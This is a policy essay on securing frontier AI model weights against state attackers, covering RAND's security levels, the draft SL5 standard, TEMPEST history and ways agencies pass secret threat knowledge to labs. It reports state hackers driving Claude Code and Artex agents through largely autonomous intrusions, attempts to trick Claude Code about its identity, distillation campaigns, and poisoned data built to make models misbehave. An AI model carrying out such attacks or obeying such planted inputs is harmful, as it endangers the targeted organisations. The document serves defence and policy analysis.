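In 2026 AI systems began to find software flaws in large numbers, through efforts such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Microsoft's MDASH. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws published in the first half of the year that AI had helped to discover. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all flaws published in that period.

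Garrity concludes that frontier models are so far "more likely to give cyber defenders an advantage", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Another of his company's figures supports his conclusion. If attackers were using AI to get ahead of software makers, a growing share of exploited flaws should be attacked by the day the flaws are published. But that share fell from 29 per cent in 2025 to 23 per cent in the first half of 2026.

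But an intelligence service that uses AI to find a software flaw doesn't report it, so it cannot appear among the 1,061. The flaw enters VulnCheck's figures only if somebody catches the service using it, and even then nobody may learn that AI was involved. The figures are therefore good evidence of how software makers and honest researchers use AI, but almost no evidence of how the NSA or its Chinese counterparts use it.

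Whether the gap narrows depends mainly on how often the two sides find the same flaws. If the maker of the flawed data-centre component in the earlier example searches its own code with a capable model, it may well find and fix the mistake that the NSA has kept secret. Each such search should reduce how long flaws like EternalBlue stay secret. EternalBlue lasted five years partly because nobody else looked hard enough in the right place. Software makers have an advantage because they have the source code and can publish a fix.

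An agency can run the same search and keep the results secret. It may have more computing power than a small manufacturer, and it can examine products whose makers never check them, such as old routers and obscure firmware. A service that has stolen source code, as the Chinese hackers may have done in 2025, can search it as the owner would. AI would therefore widen the gap in products that nobody else examines, and should narrow it in software that many people examine.

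Finding a flaw protects a computer only if its owner installs a fix. Salt Typhoon's hackers exploited a 2018 flaw because many owners had not done so. If AI leads to the publication of thousands of secret flaws, attackers can read about them too, and organisations that are slow to install fixes will have more publicly known flaws than before. For those organisations, acting on public knowledge matters more than learning what is still secret.

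AI also makes ordinary methods more productive. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese government backed used the company's Claude Code model against about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and only a few of the attempts succeeded, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. The FBI found that some intruders using the AI program Artex gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The security company CrowdStrike reported that one Chinese group used Artex to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. An intelligence service that can do this has less need to use secret methods on poorly defended targets, and can save them for targets where nothing else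 works.

Anthropic could expose the 2025 campaign because the hackers used its service. Artex lets its users choose the model, and the FBI found that most of the attackers it studied preferred inexpensive Chinese ones with few visible restrictions. As attackers move to models that no Western company runs, outsiders will lose this new source of information about state tradecraft.

Much of what the agencies know is about infiltration and tampering rather than software flaws. An AI system cannot find out by reading code which supplier a foreign service has infiltrated, which employee it has recruited, or whether someone opened a crate of servers on the way to the data centre. Public researchers are least able to work out this kind of information for themselves, and it will make up more of what an agency could add to public requirements if software flaws become harder to keep secret.

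## How far public knowledge can go: the RAND security levels and the SL5 draft standard

RAND's 2024 report on model weights and the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* are public documents that set out what it would take to stop the most capable states from stealing an AI model. They are a good test of how much people can work out without publishing secrets, but a weaker test of how much they can work out without knowing any. The experts RAND thanked include Chris Inglis and Anne Neuberger, who had both held senior posts at the NSA, and the draft's contributors include Rob Joyce. Such people cannot repeat the secrets they learned, but those secrets may still affect which dangers they tell an author to take seriously.

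### How RAND built its levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, though its report's conclusion gives 31. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government national-security staff specialising in information security, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

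RAND used the interviews and published sources to list 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It normally wanted evidence that someone had used a method in a real attack. It also included methods that most of the experts who commented on them considered new but likely, including several specific to AI. It accepted a few advanced methods without public evidence because several experts testified that states had used them, so the list depends partly on testimony that outsiders cannot check.

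The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company with basic defences. Success meant getting closer to the weights, not necessarily reaching them. RAND used rough averages of these ratings to decide which security level each measure belonged to. If a method scored 1 for criminals but 3 for a state service on an ordinary operation, the defence against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were out of reach for the three lower grades but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

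RAND thinks the leading states can carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. It counts only a handful of top-priority operations as OC5, with about ten times the people and up to a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation. It also warns against judging a defence by what an attack would cost to develop from scratch. A state can reuse tools and access it has already paid for, so its next attack may be cheap.

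The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals, and about the measures for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed much more about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They were especially divided on side-channel attacks and bulk access to zero-days, and there is little public evidence on either. If the experts with government experience knew better than the rest, the averages would not show it.

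### What a company could do in 2024

The table shows some of the measures that RAND proposes for the top three levels. Each level also includes everything below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Central storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A network with no outside connection, except for models in commercial use |
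| Eavesdropping | Regular sweeps for hidden devices | Protection against the simplest emanation attacks | Added noise, time delays and other advanced measures |
| Testing | An elite outside team that also tests insider threats | Testers with experience of intelligence agencies | An active search for zero-days |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

Many organisations had already adopted much of SL1 and SL2. SL3 mostly requires a company to give fewer people access to the weights and to make them work through software that prevents them from copying the files. SL4 is harder because RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. One of its main measures is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. This would address the gap that the NSA's April 2024 guidance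 left for weights loaded in memory. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as an important next step, and RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

Nobody could reach SL5 because companies or their suppliers still had to develop several of the measures it required, even though RAND had left out those that needed novel research or might prove impossible. RAND concluded that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A laboratory could keep its weights on an isolated network for research, but it could not serve the public from it. To make commercial use compatible with SL5, RAND recommended developing devices similar to hardware security modules but designed for AI models.

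RAND also expected that a company would need help from the national-security community to implement every SL5 measure. One of these measures is protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most sensitive compartmented secrets, which private companies have little experience providing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise suggests that companies may eventually have to ask their country's intelligence and security agencies for advice at the top end of SL4 and SL5.

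### The SL5 Task Force's draft

Lisa Thiergart, Philip Reiner and four colleagues wrote the draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. The draft is dated March 2026 and appeared as a preprint in May. By then the task force had a technical group of 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI laboratories, government specialists and staff from data-centre companies. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, with a note that this does not mean they endorse the whole draft.

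The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. For each control, it reprints NIST's text, fills in some of its blanks and adds guidance for SL5. The task force chose this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and can easily see what is new. The draft has 43 controls from ten of the catalogue's families. These are only part of SL5, since the task force plans to build the complete overlay on Impact Level 6, a US defence department security baseline.

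Version 0.1 covers facilities, hardware and the workforce because companies have to start work on them years ahead. Chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design, and a laboratory cannot easily turn an ordinary data centre into a shielded one. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into operation within six months of deciding to. It is planning for a laboratory close to automating AI research, when a stolen model could help a rival build better ones. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably not exist by the time a laboratory reaches that point if things continue as they are.

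Other proposals start with lower levels of protection. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in AI models, recommends that NIST develop voluntary standards in three phases, with protection against OC4 attackers in the second. RAND also advises companies to complete one level before investing in the next, except that a company that must climb several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures early. This exception fits the task force's timetable.

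The rules for buildings come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the American standard for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Every machine with network access to the protected models must be inside a "Red Zone", which has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, no wireless devices and normally no windows. Within the zones, the weights are on separate networks called Weight Enclaves, each in a single building. Researchers and AI agents can run untested experiments on the wider network, but only tested and signed code can run in an enclave.

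The hardware rules cover AI accelerators, the chips that run large models. An accelerator normally depends on its host computer, but the draft requires the chip to hold its own keys, deny the host access to its memory and reject unsigned code, so that an intruder who controls the host still cannot read the weights. Current chips do not meet the draft's requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation relies on a protected area in the host's processor, and the manufacturers do not claim to stop physical attacks.

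Signed code is not enough either, because an attacker who controls the host might run approved operations in an unintended order that leaks data none of them would leak alone. The draft suggests using firmware to enforce an approved sequence, or combining operations into larger blocks that engineers have checked for leaks. The task force does not yet know whether either approach will work for ordinary training.

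The draft sets five sensitivity levels for staff, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the weights. Applicants fill in a form modelled on the one for government clearances, but the employer can check it only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. The task force calls its scheme the strongest that the private sector can manage and leaves open whether it is good enough. It also doubts whether companies can monitor staff in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois, as closely as it wants. The government could help with vetting and with equipment such as the NSA-certified encryptors that only agencies and their contractors can buy.

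### A limit on how fast data can leave

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* departs most clearly from the agencies' guidance in a control called "Prevent Exfiltration". Under NIST's text, an organisation must stop information from being taken out and test whether it can be. The SL5 standard also specifies hardware that limits how much data can leave a Weight Enclave each second, even if nobody notices the theft.

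The minimum time to steal the weights is their size divided by the speed of the connection. Copying two terabytes of weights, for example, would take 23 days at one megabyte a second and more than six years at ten kilobytes a second. The slower connection can still carry over 1,500 words of English a second, enough for a few hundred researchers to read a model's answers but not for a public chatbot with millions of users. The draft suggests saving capacity by removing the model's working notes from its answers before the answers leave the enclave.

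A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size without ruining the model would need about 19 months to steal them at the slower speed, and an OC5 operation can last for years. The limit therefore has to allow for both compression and long operations. The task force has not yet set a figure for the limit, and it admits that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

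The closest recommendation in the NSA's April 2024 guidance is to keep the weights in a vault, a hardware security module or a highly restricted zone. The agencies do not limit how much data the zone's few connections can carry, so a company could follow the advice and still lose its weights in an afternoon through a single fast connection. The SL5 control protects better against an unknown flaw and does not depend on any secret. RAND had already proposed output limits in 2024. Some of its experts considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate work.

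### Screening data for hidden attacks

A laboratory also has to let in outside data, and an attacker may have planted something in them. The draft's control on "unsanctioned information" requires laboratories to screen everything a model might take in, including text, images, code and configuration files, for poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model misbehave. A related control keeps outside data in a physically separate staging area until they pass screening.

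In its 2024 guidance, the NSA also asked organisations to check inputs and inspect imported models, but it recommended scanners only where they existed. The SL5 control is stricter because nothing may enter without screening, but the scanner it needs does not exist. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that the best current defences "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and tells laboratories to invest in research. Human reviewers would examine only the data that the scanner flags or cannot process, or a sample of that data. Data poisoned in a new way could therefore pass the scanner and enter without anyone looking at it.

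As a sensible partial remedy, the draft requires laboratories to record which version of the scanner checked which data, so that they can rescan the data after a major improvement to the scanner. Rescanning does not undo damage already done, but it might reveal which models were trained on poisoned data. An intelligence agency could also help if it knew how a foreign service disguised poisoned data. The laboratory could add that knowledge to the scanner and search all the data it had already accepted.

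### Closing a route without knowing the method

The limit on outgoing data works against network theft of the weights whatever flaw the thief uses, while the scanner works only against attacks that someone has taught it to recognise. The table sorts some of the draft's other measures by this distinction, though the sorting is a judgement because most measures do a little of both.

| Measure | How much it depends on knowing the attacker's methods | What could still succeed |
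|---|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | Little | An infected device that someone carries in, as with Stuxnet |
| A hardware limit on outgoing data | Little | A stolen disk, or tampering with the limiter |
| Two encryptors from different makers, one after the other | Little | Separate flaws in both, or a weakness they share |
| Only signed code beside the weights | Little | A stolen signing key, or a flaw in approved code |
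| Background checks on staff | Some | A recruit with a clean record |
| Inspecting and X-raying components | A great deal | Tampering that inspectors have not learned to recognise |
| Screening outside data | A great deal | Poison that the scanner does not recognise |

RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd on why the first kind of measure matters. Against a persistent attacker, he said, "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach, so a defender who removes most of it does not need to know which bugs were in the part removed.

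In the earlier example of a data-centre component with a flaw known only to the NSA and perhaps a rival, inspectors would probably miss the flaw because the manufacturer built the component exactly as intended. If the component is in a server inside the enclave, the limit on outgoing data still prevents the rival from sending the weights out quickly. That protection may fail if the component is in the limiter itself, so a cautious laboratory would use a very simple limiter or put two different ones in series.

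Stray signals belong mostly with the first kind, and a public document can be far more specific about them than the agencies were. The NSA's 2024 guidance has one line on emanations. The SL5 draft requires shielded racks for systems that process the protected models, with 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, so only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets through, regardless of what an eavesdropper is looking for. The figure comes from an NSA specification, which the task force cites from a mirror of Cryptome, a website that archives government documents. The task force also cites NSA test requirements from 1992. Outsiders who copy these numbers cannot tell whether the agencies still consider them strict enough, and the task force is unsure whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

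The public draft adds least on the supply chain. For ten of the 43 controls, the added guidance is mainly to apply NIST's existing publication on supply-chain risk. This is useful advice about keeping an inventory, using several suppliers and checking for counterfeits, but a laboratory cannot learn from it that a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated a particular supplier.

Closing routes also works much better for weights than for ideas. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights lists 44 ways to steal them, and the people it consulted considered methods that rely on human sources highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. A limit on a cable doesn't stop an employee from talking. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or letting fewer people know the whole of an idea. That doesn't require secret knowledge of foreign intelligence services either, but it slows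 research because researchers learn from one another.

### Showing that a site meets SL5

RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" the corresponding class of attacker. Its definition of SL5 is more cautious, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attackers at that level. The task force's draft also uses the word "plausibly". The caution makes sense because these attackers' best methods are by definition unknown to the public.

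Compliance with a checklist is easiest to prove, because an auditor can confirm that the walls are shielded, the code is signed and two people are present. That shows the company has followed the draft, but not that the draft is sufficient, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether any measures could be. The draft does not require an outside auditor. The company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the facility, and the task force lists as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

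A site fails if testers manage to break in, but a failed attempt shows only that those methods did not work on that occasion. Nevo proposes test attacks by American intelligence agencies, which would be much harder to withstand. But the attacker in SL5 might be Chinese or Russian, and could use methods that the Americans do not know either. A long period without a known theft also proves little, since RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

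RAND's eight independent layers partly solve this problem. Suppose an attacker has a secret way through any given layer half the time. If the layers are truly independent, the attacker gets through two of them 25 per cent of the time and all eight about 0.4 per cent of the time. A defender can therefore tolerate not knowing much about how secure each layer is.

The defender's odds are much worse where any single failure is enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that even the most advanced trusted execution environments, the protected areas that make confidential computing possible, depend on dozens of components, "any one of which, if compromised, can expose the weights". With 30 such components, and a 2 per cent chance that the attacker has a secret flaw in each, the attacker has a 45 per cent chance of at least one way in. Eight layers that all rely on the same chip or the same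 administrator may amount to one layer. An engineer can look for shared dependencies in the design, but the percentages depend on which secret flaws the attacker has, and even an intelligence agency would partly be guessing about a rival.

Measures that close a route are easier to prove effective. An engineer without a clearance can measure the connection's top speed, calculate the minimum time needed to copy the weights over it, and check for a second cable. For key hardware, RAND recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. The proof covers both known and unknown attacks, as long as the factory built the chip according to the design. A claim to meet SL5 would rest partly on facts that any competent engineer could check and partly on a forecast of what a foreign intelligence service could do.

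### Where the companies are said to stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the leading AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were at or just below SL3, according to a Reuters account in *Daily Sabah*. The *Financial Times* cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter and referred to security assessments that warned of potentially catastrophic misuse. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

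The Reuters report is plausible, but the assessments in it are not certifications. RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and Reuters does not identify who made the assessments. Two careful assessors could place the same company at different levels, especially if it had adopted some SL4 measures but neglected a few from SL2.

If the report is right, the companies can at best expect to stop criminals and disloyal employees. They could not count on stopping a leading state service's ordinary operations, let alone its top-priority ones. That would be consistent with their earlier public plans. Nevo noted in his essay that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to concrete security measures for comparable models.

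Secrecy explains little of the gap between SL3 and SL4. RAND published its list of SL4 measures in 2024, and a laboratory can isolate its storage, limit its outgoing data and ban personal devices near its servers without classified information. It does need people who have dealt with state attackers, on its security team and among its testers, and many of them learned the work in an intelligence agency.

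## Ways to carry secret knowledge into a requirement

An intelligence agency can influence how companies protect themselves without revealing everything it knows. It can publish part of its knowledge, share it with a few people who have security clearances, or build it into a test that companies must pass. Governments have used at least seven such channels, mostly in fields other than AI. The channels differ in how much a company learns and how much a rival intelligence service can work out by watching.

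The flawed data-centre component is a useful test case for all seven methods. Suppose an intruder can use the flaw to extract encryption keys from the component, including the key to a laboratory's stored model weights. As before, the agency wants to protect American laboratories without losing its own ability to exploit the flaw.

### Publishing the finding but not the source

A sanitised release is intelligence that an agency publishes after removing whatever would show how it got the information. On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued one about distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. It says that since late 2024 the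 six have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The agencies say that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They also say that the companies buy access through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. According to the agencies, the companies share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and check whether a provider is deliberately degrading its answers.

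According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the signs of copying that American companies can look for include accounts that run day and night, unlike a human user's, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once, groups of accounts that act in concert, and sudden changes in identifying details. The agencies suggest giving suspected copiers shallower reasoning, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the agencies also match the copying methods to MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI, so security teams can compare them with attacks they already know.

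The agencies name the companies without explaining how they know. Their account of DeepSeek cites only the company's own technical report, for a training cost of $5.6 million that the agencies call misleading. They may have relied on American companies' logs, an informant or access to Chinese networks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had already publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation. Those accusations give the agencies some cover, because Moonshot cannot conclude that an American spy is reading its files when Anthropic could have supplied the evidence. But an American company's logs would not normally show which Chinese model was trained on the answers, so Moonshot has some reason to check for a spy.

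Possible mistakes are also hard to resolve when the agencies withhold their evidence. They say DeepSeek extracted data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. Their list of the models DeepSeek copied includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. There may be a simple explanation, such as a loosely stated date or a later update to V3, but outsiders cannot check it.

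The copiers can read the warning signs too, and can make themselves harder to detect by giving each account idle hours and increasing its usage gradually. But an account that is idle for eight hours a day collects a third less data. Good indicators for a public document are therefore ones that copiers can avoid only by slowing their own work. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) had doubted in May that the American government's plans would worry China's AI laboratories much. The advisory is also not binding, though a customer or regulator could require companies to act on such warnings within a set time.

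This channel is a poor fit for the leaking component. The six Chinese companies knew how they were distilling American models, so the agencies mainly had to protect their sources. With the component, the method of extracting keys is itself the secret. If the agency announces that intruders are extracting keys from a certain kind of equipment, a rival that has not found the flaw learns where to look. A general warning that foreign services steal keys, with advice to replace them often, reveals little, but a laboratory may then replace a leaked key with another that the same component will leak.

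### Stating the control without the reason

An agency can also put a protective measure in a public document while keeping secret which attack it defends against. The NSA's unexplained changes to the DES cipher in the 1970s are the famous example, but an older Soviet case better shows what a rival can infer from such a measure.

In 1954 the Soviet Union published standards for suppressing radio interference. The limits were much stricter for teletypewriters, which print messages sent over a wire, than for industrial motors, although teletypewriters gave off far less interference to begin with. NSA's *TEMPEST*, a secret history from 1972 that the agency later released with redactions, lists the standards among several puzzling discoveries. The obvious explanation is that Soviet engineers knew an eavesdropper could recover messages from a teletypewriter's stray signals. They had published nothing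 about eavesdropping, but the stricter limits for teletypewriters were a clue to the risk.

The agency can avoid leaving such a clue by making the rule broader. It might ask laboratories to split the key to their weights between two components from different manufacturers, so that a leak from one would be useless. If the rule covers every component that handles keys, a rival learns only that the agency thinks some component could fail, which any competent engineer would assume. A rule about one type of component would be cheaper to follow but would reveal which type has the flaw.

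Withholding the reason also causes trouble inside the company. A laboratory might buy two brands that contain the same flawed part, follow the rule as written, and pass an audit, because neither the buyer nor the auditor knew what the rule was for. The agency could prevent this by requiring different designs as well as different manufacturers, but an attentive rival learns a little more from each extra condition.

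### A public rule with a secret annex

Governments have used this channel longest for emanations, the stray signals that electronic equipment gives off. TEMPEST began as the NSA's cover name for the problem and later also became the usual name for protection against it. The public could know that sensitive government equipment had to pass a TEMPEST test, but most people were not allowed to read the documents that contained the limits and test methods.

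The NSA history traces the discovery to 1943, when a researcher at Bell's laboratory was testing a device that the American forces used to encrypt teletype messages. Each time the machine advanced a step, an instrument in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike, and the researcher found he could read the original message from the spikes. The army's Signal Corps did not believe anyone could do this in practice, so Bell put engineers in a building across the street from one of the corps's cipher centres in New York, about 80 feet away. They recorded signals for an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about three-quarters of the text.

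Bell proposed three remedies that remain the basis of the field. Shielding keeps the signals inside the machine, filtering removes them from power and communication lines, and masking hides them among other signals. Written rules came only in the early 1950s, after the CIA rediscovered the problem. The NSA's predecessor ordered signals-intelligence stations to control a 200-foot zone around their cipher centres, run at least ten teletype machines at once, or obtain a waiver.

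The figure of 200 feet was "quite arbitrary", according to the agency's history. It was the largest zone that officials thought most stations could maintain, though they also believed that eavesdropping from farther away would be very difficult. People outside the agency could not see how officials had arrived at the figure, so they might well have given it more authority than it deserved, for example by assuming that eavesdropping stopped working at 200 feet.

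By the 1980s the United States and NATO had detailed test standards for electromagnetic emissions. Van Eck, who worked in the research laboratory of the Dutch post and telephone company, named these standards in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985) but could not say what they contained. He noted that defence specialists had known about eavesdropping on such emissions for more than twenty years. Advice on preventing it was not freely available. Businesses left their equipment unprotected because people generally believed that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could pick up the signals.

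Van Eck showed that an ordinary television set could display the contents of a computer screen from a distance. The signals from screens of the time closely resembled a television broadcast, so the television needed only the right timing signals. A circuit that supplied these cost about $15, and an amateur could build it in a few days. He got a clear picture from about 50 metres away, or 10 metres if the screen had a metal case. He estimated that a better antenna and other favourable conditions could extend these ranges to about 1 kilometre and 200 metres respectively. In February 1985 he repeated the experiment in London with the BBC, from a van with a ten-metre mast, and none of the many people who watched asked what the team was doing.

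None of the screens van Eck measured exceeded the limits then proposed for radio interference from office equipment. Those public limits protected radio and television reception, so a manufacturer could meet them and still sell a screen that a neighbour could read. The experts who knew how to set a limit against eavesdropping had put it in secret documents. As a cheap, partial remedy, van Eck proposed drawing the lines of the picture in a changing, scrambled order. He estimated that this would add about $20 to the price of a terminal, and considered it adequate protection for most homes and offices.

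Secrecy about the basic phenomenon may have kept more from businesses than from rival states. The Soviet standard suggests that Moscow knew by 1954. The NSA's history also describes an antenna hidden on a Japanese hospital, which an American officer found in 1962 across the street from his cipher centre, and a metal grid hidden in the ceiling of the American embassy in Moscow. There were better reasons to keep the exact limits secret. An attacker who knows how much signal a machine may still give off knows how sensitive a receiver he needs, and strict limits may reveal how good the agency's own receivers are. But *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* later reported that digital processing equipment once restricted to well-funded spies was within reach of amateurs, and that some flat screens were at least as vulnerable as older displays.

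For the leaking component, the public rule could require equipment that handles the keys to leading models to meet a classified annex. The annex would identify the component, describe how to tell whether an installed one is vulnerable, and list safe replacements. Cleared engineers would then know what to do, and would not buy the same flawed part under another name. A rival would learn from the public rule that the agency has concerns about key-handling equipment, and could try to recruit someone who had read the annex. The annex proposed in the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act could include this kind of detail.

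### Briefing a few people with clearances

If the agency has to act within days, it can invite the security chiefs of the leading laboratories to a secure room and tell them which component to replace. This is the fastest way to pass on a precise secret. The agency can also answer questions and correct misunderstandings on the spot, which it cannot do with a document. Only a few people learn the secret, and nobody has to agree on a text.

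In a large data centre, one person cannot secretly replace thousands of components. The security chief needs funders, engineers and a supplier, and is not allowed to tell any of them why. If several laboratories suddenly stop using the same product, its manufacturer will notice, and so may a foreign intelligence service that watches the market. The laboratories can disguise the change as a routine upgrade, but then they can replace the components only as fast as a routine upgrade would.

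The American army tried this channel between the wartime discovery of emanations and the written rules of the 1950s. Bell had built a shielded version of the encryption device, but the Signal Corps rejected it because the casing trapped heat and made the machine hard to operate and repair. The corps instead warned its commanders and advised them to control an area about 100 feet across around each communications centre. After the war, most of the people who knew about the problem returned to civilian life, and officials dispersed or destroyed the files. According to the NSA history, the problem "was, apparently, forgotten" until 1951, when the CIA experimented with the same device and found that it could read messages a quarter of a mile down the line.

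AI companies have much higher staff turnover than a wartime army, so they could lose such knowledge faster. A briefing also leaves an auditor little to check, because the company may not be allowed to keep notes of what the agency said. A board member without a clearance has to take the security chief's word that the expensive replacement was necessary.

In an April 2026 memo, the White House said the US government "has information indicating" that foreign entities were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. The government intended to share information about the campaigns with American AI companies and help them coordinate their response. This would not necessarily require security clearances, and much of the useful information about distillation is in the companies' own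 logs.

### Approving products against secret criteria

Buyers may need only the name of a safe product, and the TEMPEST standards worked partly this way. According to the little information van Eck could find, manufacturers submitted equipment for tests supervised by a special American committee, and products that passed went onto a "preferred product list". A government office could buy from the list without knowing the emission limits or employing anyone who understood emanations.

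A buyer could estimate the secret limits by taking a listed product apart, studying its shielding and measuring the signals it still emitted. Manufacturers therefore needed US government approval to export a listed product or sell it to the public. This protected the limits, but it also kept the safest equipment from the private businesses that van Eck was worried about.

For the leaking component, the agency would test all components of that type and leave the flawed one off its list of approved products. Laboratories could switch to an approved product without needing cleared staff, and an auditor could check the equipment in the racks against the list. But a rival would notice if the most popular product on the market was missing, and could buy it and an approved one to compare them. The agency can make this harder by testing for many things at once, so that products fail for various reasons,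 and by testing slowly enough that a missing product may just not have been tested yet.

The manufacturer is a harder problem because it will want to know why its best-selling product failed, and it has the designs and engineers to find out. If it does, it will probably fix the flaw for everyone, so the agency has a reason to be vague or to delay the test.

Britain has had a related arrangement, though not an approved-product list, for equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer. A centre in Banbury evaluated a range of Huawei products used in British networks. It belonged to Huawei's British company, but the NCSC directed it, and an oversight board was meant to ensure its independence. A board like this can vouch for the testers' methods to people who cannot see all the findings. The government has since closed the board and replaced it with "stronger departmental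 governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *All National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) articles*, so outsiders now have to rely more on officials.

### Putting the knowledge into a test

Since 2014, the Bank of England and Britain's financial regulators have run CBEST, a scheme in which hired specialists attack a bank's live systems as real attackers would. A Bank director, quoted in eTeknix's *Bank of England Unveils New Framework to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, said its purpose was to use "the best available threat intelligence from government and elsewhere". The published rules set out how to organise a test but do not include the intelligence behind the attack.

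A regulator usually asks a bank to take the test, and the two agree which services are important enough to include. The bank hires one accredited company to gather intelligence and another to carry out the attack. The intelligence company studies the bank from outside, works out who might attack it and writes scenarios based on real cases. The testers turn the scenarios into a plan and try to reach agreed targets inside the bank. Only a small group of senior staff know about the test, so the bank's defenders respond as if the attack were real. The bank then fixes the weaknesses under the regulator's supervision.

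The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2016) included GCHQ in this process when a test required it, for example because the tested bank was part of the critical national infrastructure. GCHQ reviewed drafts of the intelligence company's two reports, typically for three weeks, and sent comments. It then presented an update on its own findings at a three-hour workshop with the bank, the regulators and both hired companies. The intelligence company had to deal with GCHQ's comments before the reports were final. GCHQ could thus have steered testers towards a realistic attack, or away from an outdated one, without explaining how it knew which attacks were realistic.

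The agency's role is less visible in the 2024 edition. The workshop in the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* brings together the bank being tested, the regulator and the two hired companies, and the regulator reviews the reports. The web version, the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, mentions that the NCSC provides a free early-warning service, which includes some threat information that banks cannot get elsewhere. The regulator checks whether the bank has registered for it. CBEST now seems to depend mainly on commercial intelligence, so it is good evidence that regulators can organise such tests, but weaker evidence that agencies will keep supplying secret information for them.

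An agency could use this kind of test for the leaking component without mentioning the component to anyone, even the testers. It would ask them to start with a copy of the key to the laboratory's weights, as if an attacker had obtained it, and try to extract the weights. If they succeed, the laboratory learns that losing one key is enough to lose its model. It can then split the key, or restrict the connections through which anyone could copy the weights. The Bank already encourages banks to simulate dishonest insiders and compromised suppliers, because defences are often weaker inside a network than at its edge.

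A rival that found out about the test would learn little, since many companies test what happens when a key leaks. But the laboratory would not know that the danger already existed, and it might give the repair low priority unless a regulator with access to the secret set a deadline. The test would also leave the flawed component in place, where it could leak other keys.

CBEST is slow and covers one organisation at a time. The average test took six to seven months according to the 2016 guide, and nine to twelve months according to the 2024 guide. Unlike spies, testers have to obey the law and avoid damage. Physical attacks may also be outside the scheme's scope, so a test of an AI laboratory that copied it exactly might not check whether an intruder could walk into the data centre.

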